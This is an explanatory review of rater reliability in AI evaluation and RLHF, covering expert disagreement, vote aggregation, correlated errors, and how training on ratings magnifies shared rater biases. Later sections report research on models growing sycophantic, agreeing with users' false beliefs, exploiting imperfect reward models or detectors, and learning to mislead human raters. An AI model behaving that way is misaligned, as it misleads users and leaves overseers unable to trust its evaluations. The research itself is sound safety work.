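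Comments from Kim's scientists show more clearly what a specialist contributes. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for giving too little detail for others to reproduce its analysis. A scientist in the field agreed that the detail was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the laboratory, CERN, keeps such material internal and does not expect authors to release it. A rater from another field might well have accepted the criticism. Complaints like this scientist's were the most common kind about the AI reviewers, with 54 comments.

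These comments cannot show how much accuracy falls outside a rater's field, because each scientist worked only on papers they felt qualified to judge. Specialists may also be too forgiving of their field's habits. For example, someone who thinks physicists should publish more of their analysis could reasonably side with GPT-5.2.

### Legitimate differences of view

Some disagreement remains even among professionals with the relevant expertise. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions, about a tenth of the total. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees may have disagreed without either misreading the papers, because a conference with limited space has to choose among many sound papers, and committees can weigh novelty,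 rigour and usefulness differently.

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study such disagreement as part of expert judgement instead of always treating it as noise. Nine experts, three of them language-processing researchers and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, novelty and market size. Lin and colleagues then tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores. With no examples from the expert, the model matched 2% to 34% of the scores, depending on the expert. After training on a few of the expert's scores, it matched 22% to 46%. If the experts had all applied the same standard, the model should have matched them about equally well.

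The experts also described their criteria in a questionnaire. Lin and colleagues first adjusted the model using only an expert's professional background, then added that expert's stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts, by 0.8 to 13.3 percentage points. The researchers suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they cannot put into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so some may be rationalisations. The method may also have been at fault, because the researchers inserted the criteria by editing the model's internal parameters, and a larger model that could simply read them might have used them better.

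The model matched scores that depended on the text of the proposal more easily than scores that required outside knowledge or a value judgement. Some of these harder scores depend on facts. If two experts give very different estimates of the size of a market, at least one is wrong, whereas they can legitimately disagree about how much novelty is worth.

In a separate group process, physicians had labelled some HealthBench conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Physicians grading the answers disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked information or was unclearly worded, compared with 13.4% where the medical evidence itself was ambiguous and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians can evidently agree on how well an answer handles an open medical question, but they have more trouble when they must guess at facts about the patient.

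Supplying the missing facts might therefore prevent some disagreements that look like differences of view, but not most of them, because the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians split. The comparison also did not adjust for the criterion being judged, which could account for some of the difference, since split rates ranged from 19% to 30% across HealthBench's seven themes.

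### Expertise and a pleasing manner

Knowledge helps raters recognise false statements, but it may not stop a pleasing tone from influencing their ratings. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, asked 161 people to rate advice on self-discipline from Reddit users, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5. Each person read two posts and rated four unlabelled replies to each. On average, both models scored higher than even the top-voted human replies on all six scales, including effectiveness, clarity and supportiveness.

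Raters found GPT-4o's replies slightly more sycophantic than GPT-5's, meaning that they seemed more concerned with pleasing the person than with objective guidance, but rated them slightly better on every other scale, including effectiveness. This is only weak evidence that a pleasing manner raised the ratings, because GPT-4o may have given better advice and nobody checked whether the advice worked. The two models did not differ significantly when raters ranked the replies from best to worst.

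These raters' expertise is also doubtful. Kumar and colleagues call them experts, but recruited them on Prolific from people who reported working as teachers, therapists, personal trainers, human resources staff or in similar jobs. The researchers acknowledge that these raters may not technically be experts.

Kumar and colleagues found a larger effect of presentation in a second experiment, with 49 raters recruited in the same way. A language model revised the top Reddit replies, either with or without suggestions from the first group of raters. Without suggestions, it nearly tripled the replies' average length, from 113 words to 317. With suggestions and an instruction to keep the length similar, the average was 120 words.

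The raters compared both versions of the human reply with two revisions of GPT-4o's advice. They ranked the long human version best overall and the short one last, even though people with the same kinds of jobs as the raters had suggested the changes in the short one. The long replies may have contained more useful advice, but the result also fits the Steyvers experiments, in which longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

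The GDPval graders had stronger credentials, but appearance seems to have influenced them too. Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the best results, was especially strong on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was especially strong on accuracy. Good presentation is part of professional work, so rewarding it is a mistake only if it keeps graders from noticing weak content.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that raters rewarded attractive formatting even when the content was no better. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, compared with 45% to 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. But Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tended to come from different occupations, so the type of work may explain the difference.

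Patwardhan and colleagues also tried a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its layouts and its facts. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt covered both layout and facts, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from appearance. A cleaner test would give professionals the same content in a plain and a polished layout, plant errors in both, and count how many they catch in each.

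Expertise probably does less to keep raters from being swayed by a pleasing manner when they judge personal advice than when they judge translations, because advice has no original text to check it against.

### Knowing when one is wrong

Mistakes by professional raters would do less harm if the raters knew which of their verdicts were doubtful. Researchers could test a rater's calibration by asking for a probability with each verdict and checking, for example, whether about 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence match the reference labels. Neither the HealthBench data nor the ratings by Kim's scientists include such probabilities, so researchers cannot tell from them whether the raters who were wrong felt unsure.

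The pathologists' self-agreement and Lin's questionnaire are only indirect evidence about overconfidence, because neither study measured confidence. If a pathologist gives two incompatible diagnoses for the same biopsy, at least one is wrong, so anyone who felt certain both times was overconfident at least once. But pathologists may well have felt unsure about exactly the biopsies on which they later changed their minds. Lin's questionnaire is relevant because if experts cannot accurately describe how they reach their scores, they may also find it hard to notice when their reasoning goes wrong.

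Reliable warnings from raters would be useful because contested cases are hard to identify in other ways. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on from features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion. Their best model scored 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A professional's confidence is not good evidence that a verdict is right until someone has compared that confidence with reference labels.

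### Errors in expert answer keys

Reference labels often come from professionals, so professional mistakes also distort the tests researchers use to find rater errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In June 2026 its developer, the research organisation Epoch AI, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The share with wrong answers may be lower, since a problem's wording can also be faulty.

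Expert reviewers had missed these errors. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. A reviewer who reads the solution without working through the problem independently can easily miss a mistake. AI helped find the errors. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but planned a full human review before releasing new scores.

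Answer keys for programming tasks have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that people had reviewed for quality, with automatic tests that check solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six experienced software engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the audited tasks, and many of the tests rejected working solutions.

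The 59.4% does not apply to the whole set, because a good model is more likely to fail a task with a faulty test. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 16% of the full set would be flawed.

Errors in an answer key can make a good rater look bad. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and the key mislabels one in ten of the right answers and one in ten of the wrong ones. The key labels 18 answers as wrong, but 9 of these are right. A perfect rater accepts those 9, so their measured false positive rate is 50%. A rater who made the same mistakes as the key would have a measured rate of zero.

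## What averaging over many raters removes and what it leaves

When single raters are unreliable, researchers often ask several people to judge the same answer and combine their verdicts. This reduces errors that differ from person to person, such as slips and individual quirks, because one rater's mistake tends to cancel another's. It does not remove a shared bias, an error that many raters make in the same direction. Trust in a confident tone and a preference for answers that agree with the user can both be shared biases.

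### Majority votes

Suppose five raters judge whether an answer is correct. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

So the five together are right 84% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published this kind of calculation in 1785. He also showed that adding voters makes the majority less accurate when each voter is right less than half the time. This would happen if a confident falsehood lowered each rater's accuracy to 40%.

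| Number of raters | Majority right if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

A real set of answers contains both kinds. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are ordinary and 20 are confident falsehoods. One rater makes about 36 errors, 12 of them on the confident falsehoods. A majority vote of eleven raters makes only about 21 errors, but 15 of them are on the confident falsehoods. The rise in overall accuracy from 64% to 79% hides the fact that the panel accepts more of the confident falsehoods than a single rater would.

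A majority vote can also discard errors that someone noticed. Suppose each rater independently spots a quarter of all factual errors and wrongly reports an error in 5% of sound answers. With three raters, a majority vote catches 16% of the errors, and with eleven it catches 3%. If one report is enough to reject an answer, three raters catch 58% of the errors and eleven catch 96%, but three also reject 14% of sound answers and eleven reject 43%. This rule helps only if different raters notice different errors, because if they all notice the same quarter, no way of counting votes will find the rest.

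### Raters who make the same mistakes

Raters' errors are correlated when one rater is more likely to be wrong on an answer that another rater got wrong. If n raters have an average correlation of r between their errors, their average carries about as much information as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent ratings divides the variance by n, but correlation multiplies what remains by 1 + (n − 1)r. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.3 are therefore worth 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 3.3. No number of raters can be worth more than 1/r, which is also 3.3 here.

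*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. In a simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns was right about 94% of the time.

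People's errors overlapped less than the models' did. On this task and two similar ones, Kohli gives human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, and the lower figure implies a correlation of at most 0.25 between their errors. However, the same annotators supplied the reference labels, so a mistake that most of them made counted as the right answer. The comparison therefore could not detect the biases that people share most widely.

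The effective number measures how precise an average is, not how close it is to the truth. In *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020), a crowd's average guess for the length of a paper strip was 1.8% too low, but its average guess for the number of pages in a book was 28.4% too low. More guesses from the same kind of people would have made the second average more precise without bringing it closer to the true number.

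Independence is also harder to define than the formula suggests. On the 20 confident falsehoods in the earlier example, the raters decide independently but are usually wrong. Across all 100 answers, each rater is right 64% of the time, but their errors are correlated because they tend to be wrong on the same 20 answers. If their errors were independent, the majority vote of 101 such raters would be right 99.8% of the time. But it is right on only about 80% of the answers, and adding more raters would not help.

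In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a fundamental tension of this kind between voters' independence and their competence. They argue that the claim of infallibility for huge groups depends on unjustified assumptions, but they defend the more modest claim that larger groups are more reliable. In the mixed set, accuracy rises with panel size but levels off at 80%, which fits both conclusions.

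### Working conditions

Raters might also share a bias because of their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained strain, for example from repeated exposure to disturbing material, shifts the preferences of many raters at once. They expect strained raters to favour answers that validate a user's feelings immediately and at length. There is no data on this hypothesis yet. The evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from people who compare AI answers.

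The model separates a shift in the average from a correlation between raters. If strain affects a fraction f of the ratings and changes the chance that a rater prefers an answer by δ, the average preference changes by f × δ. For example, if strain affects 20% of ratings and raises that chance by 15 percentage points, an answer that would have won 50% of the time wins 53%. Hiring more people under the same conditions doesn't remove this three-point shift, even if every rater decides independently.

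Correlation doesn't change the three points, but it makes them harder to detect. In one of the paper's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. They provide about as much information as 48 independent raters, so the margin of error is roughly 14 points. All these values are invented, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among people who rate answers for training.

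The most direct test would track whether individual raters' preference for validating answers grows with exposure over time, but it requires records that companies keep private. If preferences stayed stable after researchers accounted for changes in topics, models and instructions, the hypothesis would lose support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot with public models to test whether they can measure the style of answer reliably, not whether strain causes it.

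### Estimating error rates from agreement

A majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 that gives better raters more weight, and it needs no reference labels to identify them. They developed it to recover patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), which calls it a workhorse of crowd labelling. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of labelled video clips, used it in four steps:

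1. Guess the correct label for each item from the raters' labels.
2. Treat those guesses as the truth and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Guess the labels again, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the error rates are low enough or a set number of rounds is complete.

The method estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true label. When answers are either correct or wrong, this gives each rater's true positive rate and false positive rate.

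A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose rater A is right 90% of the time and raters B and C are each right 60% of the time, whether the answer is correct or wrong. If they err independently, A agrees with B on 58% of answers (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) and with C on another 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. A researcher who sees only these percentages can work backwards, because for any two independent raters with accuracies p and q,

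2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The three pairs give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution is an accuracy of 90% for A and 60% each for B and C. The researcher can now weight the votes by accuracy. If A rejects an answer that B and C accept, A's vote multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 9, while the other two votes together divide them by 2.25. If correct and wrong answers are equally common, this answer is four times as likely to be wrong as right, though a majority vote would have accepted it.

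The equations have a second solution, in which the raters are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time. Raters who are mostly wrong can agree with each other as often as raters who are mostly right, so a researcher has to assume that the raters are mostly right.

The method fails when raters share a bias. Suppose A checks every fact and is always right, while B and C judge by tone, always give the same verdict as each other and are right 60% of the time. A then agrees with each of them on 60% of answers. The same equations now give B and C an accuracy of 100% and A an accuracy of 60%, the reverse of their true accuracies, so the method gives the most weight to B and C.

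The calculation fails because Dawid and Skene assumed that raters err independently once the true label is fixed. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out a related assumption, that a rater's response depends on an item only through its true label. For AI answers, this would mean a rater is as likely to catch a confident falsehood as a hesitant one, which the experiments on assertiveness contradict.

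Kohli tried the Dawid-Skene method and an accuracy-weighted vote on panels of AI judges. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have had. Knowing which judges are most accurate helps little when those judges get the same items wrong as the others.

### The surprisingly popular answer

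If most raters are wrong, a minority may still have the information needed to correct them. In 2017, Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a way to find it. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule picks the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 80% of people say yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect 90% of people to say yes. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many people get this wrong, so they correctly predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is 88% yes and 12% no. Since 20% actually say no, which is more than the predicted 12%, "no" is surprisingly popular, and the rule picks it.

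The rule works because people who are unsure have to allow for both possibilities when they predict how others will answer. Perhaps 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 80% say yes when it is not. Predictions then fall between 80% and 95%, so the actual share of 80% is below their average. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) describes the formal result that the rule is certain to find the correct answer as the crowd grows without limit, even if the average member does worse than chance.

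Researchers could use the rule on AI answers by asking raters whether an answer is correct and what share of other raters will accept it. Suppose 60% of raters accept a confident falsehood and predict that 80% will accept it. The 40% who reject it realise how convincing it sounds and predict that 60% will accept it. The average prediction is 72%, above the actual 60%, so the rule correctly rejects the answer.

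The result depends on whether the better-informed raters know how unusual their knowledge is. If they think the error is obvious and predict that only 20% of raters will accept the answer, the average prediction falls to 56%. Actual acceptance is 60%, so acceptance is now surprisingly popular and the rule gives the wrong result. A translator or physician who has forgotten what beginners don't know could easily overestimate how many raters will notice the error. The rule also fails if no rater has noticed it.

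The rule also needs many raters. With five, the share who accept an answer has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, which is larger than the 12-point gap between 60% and 72%. Making that gap twice the standard error takes nearly 70 raters. Raters must also answer honestly. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original rule was designed for people who do not answer strategically. Raters who are paid for agreeing with others have a reason to report the popular answer instead of their own.

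Most tests of the method have used questions of fact, such as state capitals, according to *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*. Some evidence suggests that people's predictions about others' answers are useful more widely. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, used such predictions to combine probability forecasts on 500 yes-or-no problems, and their method significantly outperformed the existing methods they compared it with. The rule is less useful when raters choose between two sound answers by taste, because there is then no correct minority to recover.

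### More raters or more items

A fixed budget can pay for a few ratings of many items or many ratings of a few items. In *Forest vs Tree* (2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology used simulations to find out which gives more repeatable comparisons between two models. They fitted the simulations to real sets of labels, including toxicity labels for social media comments and safety labels for chatbot conversations.

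In each simulation, model A drew its responses from the same distribution as the human raters, while model B's responses had added noise, so model A was better by design. The researchers varied the number of items and the number of responses per item, which was the same for the raters and both models, and checked when a statistical test could detect the difference.

The researchers compared several measures of performance. Accuracy is how often a model's most common label matches the raters'. Total variation compares the share of responses each label received. If 60% of raters call a comment toxic and 55% of a model's responses do, the most common label is the same but the shares differ by five points. The table gives the smallest budget they found sufficient when noise made up 30% of model B's response probabilities, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget.

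| Labels | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 possible labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 possible labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

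Accuracy against the majority vote usually benefited more from extra items, while total variation needed many raters per item. The exception in the table is the set with 12 labels. The most common label in the distribution fitted to it drew only about 27% of responses, so it plausibly took many raters to establish which label was most common. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten.

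Extra responses can even hide a real difference in accuracy, because they average away the noise that makes model B worse. In simulations based on the toxicity labels, with less noise and a budget of 2,500 responses, model A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one response on each of 2,500 items, but only 41% of the time with 100 responses on each of 25 items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found that studies ranked systems more consistently when they collected one rating per document than when they collected two ratings on half as many documents.

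Rating only a few items also carries a risk that the simulations probably understate. With 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings covers about eight comments. The simulations gave model B the same proportion of noise on every item, but a real model may do well on most topics and badly on a few, and eight comments could miss all the topics it handles badly. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of noise or check their results on newly collected data.

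The advice also depends on what the ratings are for. People can reasonably differ on whether a joke is offensive, so the range of opinion is worth measuring. But a precise estimate of how many people believe a drug dose is correct does not establish that it is. The simulations treat the raters' responses as the standard, so the better model is by definition the one that more closely resembles them. If most raters share a bias, a larger panel will reproduce it more reliably.

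Rater habits can further increase the number of ratings needed. A strict rater tends to be strict on every item, so researchers learn less from 20 ratings by one person than from 20 ratings by different people. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, ran new simulations that tracked who gave each rating. In the toxicity data, the same people had labelled whole batches of 20 comments. When the simulation accounted for these batches, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Public datasets often omit the rater identifiers needed for this correction.

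## How training on ratings magnifies rater errors

A bias that raters share can do more harm when developers train a model on the ratings than when they only use them to compare models. A slight preference for answers that agree with the user shifts the scores in a comparison only slightly, but training on it makes the model agree more often, and the effect grows as the developer optimizes more strongly for high ratings. If raters choose the agreeable answer about six times in ten, training on their ratings can produce a model that nearly always agrees.

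### How a reward changes a model

Shapira and colleagues trace how a bias in raters' choices passes into a reward model, and then into the model that writes the answers. Their mathematics is easiest to follow if we start with the reward.

Developers start with a base model, meaning here the model as it was before training on ratings. It could answer any prompt in many ways, each with some probability. Training raises the probability of answers with high rewards, but developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from the base model. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. Training then tries to maximise

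average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence

where β is the strength of the training. A larger β makes reward count for more and distance for less. The best possible result has a simple form:

new probability = base probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the base model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the base model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction, and β is 2. Training then multiplies the probability of each agreeing answer by e^(2 × 0.5), or 2.72, relative to each correction. The weights before division by Z are 0.30 × 2.72 = 0.82 for agreement and 0.70 for correction. Agreement's share is 0.82 / 1.52, so the trained model agrees 54% of the time.

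In the Bradley-Terry model, two answers differ in score by 0.5 when raters prefer the higher-scoring one 62% of the time, so a gap of this size does not require extreme raters. In the table, the gap stays at 0.5 while the strength of training and the base model's behaviour vary.

| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if the base model agrees 30% of the time | Agreement if the base model agrees 2% of the time |
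|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 2% |
| 1 | 41% | 3% |
| 2 | 54% | 5% |
| 5 | 84% | 20% |
| 10 | 98% | 75% |

Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly vanishes when the base model is confident in its knowledge, because it then produces few answers that agree with the user for training to favour. The right-hand column shows this for weak training. Strong training can still make a rare error common if the reward gap stays the same.

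### When an error becomes more common

The same calculation works for any property of an answer. Let g be 1 if an answer has the property and 0 if it does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the share of answers with that property by

new share − base share = Cov(g, e^(β × reward)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base model's answers. It is positive when answers with the property tend to get larger weights than the others. In the example, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1), or 0.361, and dividing by 1.515 gives the rise of 24 percentage points.

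If g measures assertiveness, the formula gives the change in assertiveness. It also applies to the long, validating answers that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to prefer. If g measures correctness and the rewards are unrelated to correctness, the covariance is zero and training does not change accuracy, however much the reward rises.

For weak training, the change is roughly β × Cov(g, reward). Agreement then becomes more common when agreeing answers earn more on average than corrections:

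average reward of agreeing answers > average reward of corrections

This is the mean-gap condition. In the example, the approximation gives a rise of 2 × 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21 points, close to the exact rise of 24 points.

The condition is less reliable for strong training, because e^(β × reward) gives extra weight to the answers with the highest rewards. If a few corrections receive much higher rewards than any agreeing answer, strong training can reduce agreement even when weak training would increase it.

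### How raters' choices create the gap

A reward gap between agreement and correction can come only from comparisons in which a rater chooses between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the probability p that raters prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then average the log-odds over all these pairs. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has learned them perfectly, this average equals the mean reward gap.

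Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose that all corrections are equally good, and that nine in ten agreeing answers are pleasant and beat a correction 60% of the time. The tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09, because the fawning answer's log-odds are negative enough to outweigh the other nine. Agreement therefore has the lower average reward, and very weak training would make it slightly rarer.

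With β at 2, however, the fawning answers almost disappear and the pleasant ones become more common. A base model that agreed 30% of the time would end up agreeing 46% of the time. A developer who checked only the average reward would expect agreement to fall.

Real reward models do not learn raters' choices perfectly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean gap is at least

average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

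where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting these choices, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If they lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, the gap can fall short of the average log-odds by at most 0.22. A rater bias of 0.5 would then certainly produce a reward for agreement. With an average error of 5 points, the possible shortfall is 0.56, so the proof no longer guarantees it.

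### Choosing the best of several drafts

Developers can also use a reward model without training the answering model any further. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N drafts and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The change in the share of answers with property g is then

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than the one in question. Only an answer's rank matters here. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, selection returns a correction only when all N drafts are corrections. With a base rate of 30%, agreement rises to 76% with four drafts and to over 99% with sixteen, whether the reward gap is 0.5 or 0.01. In practice, the scores of agreeing and correcting answers overlap, which weakens the effect.

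### Tests on real reward models

To test whether real reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used prompts from Sharma's work on sycophancy. In some, the user suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user tells the model that its first answer was wrong and asks whether it is sure.

For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. The answers written to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer, and similar for reward models with about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters.

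The researchers next applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, which had not been told to agree with or correct the user. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts. Some of this match was to be expected, because the same reward model measured the gaps and selected the answers. But the gaps evidently weren't limited to answers written under instructions.

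The 30% to 40% figure is a less certain measure of how often reward models favour agreement itself. An instruction to support the user may also produce a warmer or more assertive style, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Agreement was not always an error either, since in one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one example prompt asks for the model's favourite colour. The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the gaps, which is needed to predict whether sycophancy rises or falls across all prompts combined.

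Shapira and colleagues found more sycophancy in a model trained by reinforcement learning on a reward model than in the version it started from. The starting point of such a comparison matters because training on ratings usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) tested models on 817 multiple-choice questions about common falsehoods before and after both stages. Accuracy fell by an average of 25%, but supervised fine-tuning contributed most of the drop, so comparing only the original and final models would have wrongly attributed all of it to the ratings.

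### A penalty for agreement

If biased ratings reward agreement with false beliefs, developers can subtract the reward again. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that prevents training from increasing agreement on a given prompt:

penalty = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over corrections. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the worked example, m₁ is 2.72 times m₀, so the penalty is ½ × ln(2.72), or 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing answer makes the two averages equal, so the trained model agrees 30% of the time, as the base model did.

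The penalty is minimal in that, of all models that agree with the user no more often than the base model does, it produces the one closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training. For example, training still raises the probability of a clear correction relative to a muddled one by as much as it would without the penalty.

The penalty only brings the model back to endorsing false beliefs 30% of the time, so it stops training from increasing this tendency but does not correct what was already in the base model. It also applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, so somebody has to identify those prompts. A penalty on all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right.

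Developers also need an automatic detector of agreement, and Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector can exploit its mistakes. A model might, for example, learn to support the user through selective framing that the detector misses. They did not test their own penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement score from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. That work did not measure whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty.

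### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect in reward models. Human ratings would have cost too much for an experiment of this size, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human raters. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on those choices.

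When they trained a language model to score well on a small reward model, or picked the best of many drafts, the large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the large model's score followed the curve

score = d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = a/2b and is back to its starting value at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the best point wastes the entire gain. The researchers chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

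Random errors in the reward could not have caused this fall alone. Gao and colleagues consider a reward that equals an answer's true quality plus independent random noise. Selecting for high rewards then partly selects for answers whose noise happened to be high. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, answers that score 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point better than average. True quality therefore still rises with the reward, but half as fast. For quality to fall, the reward must contain another kind of error, such as credit for a feature that is correlated with quality in ordinary answers but not in extreme ones.

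Developers therefore have reason to worry more about biases that raters share than about careless slips. Slips that don't depend on an answer's content make training less efficient, but if raters consistently reward answers for sounding confident, training can push a model towards worse answers.

More ratings help with slips, though slowly. Small reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance in Gao's experiments, and they improved with more data after that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a formula for the gain that training can achieve:

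gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the possible gain by only about 41%, and only if K is large enough. The formula also implies that developers should let a model move further from its starting point as they collect more ratings, but each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies only a small, fixed increase in K. If they raise K by more than that, they risk training on the reward model's errors.

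Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. The formula fitted the results closely, and random noise in the choices did not change its form.

In both studies, the model that stood in for the raters also defined what counted as a good answer, so it could not be biased. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw therefore came entirely from the reward model's errors in imitating that stand-in. Human raters also make errors of their own. More comparisons help the reward model match the raters more closely but don't correct the raters' errors, so if the raters are biased, the reward model copies their bias more accurately.

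### An experiment with human raters

To measure the gap between ratings and the truth, researchers have to ask people to judge a model's answers before and after training, then compare those judgements with reference labels. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two models of about 7 billion parameters, small and old by today's standards.

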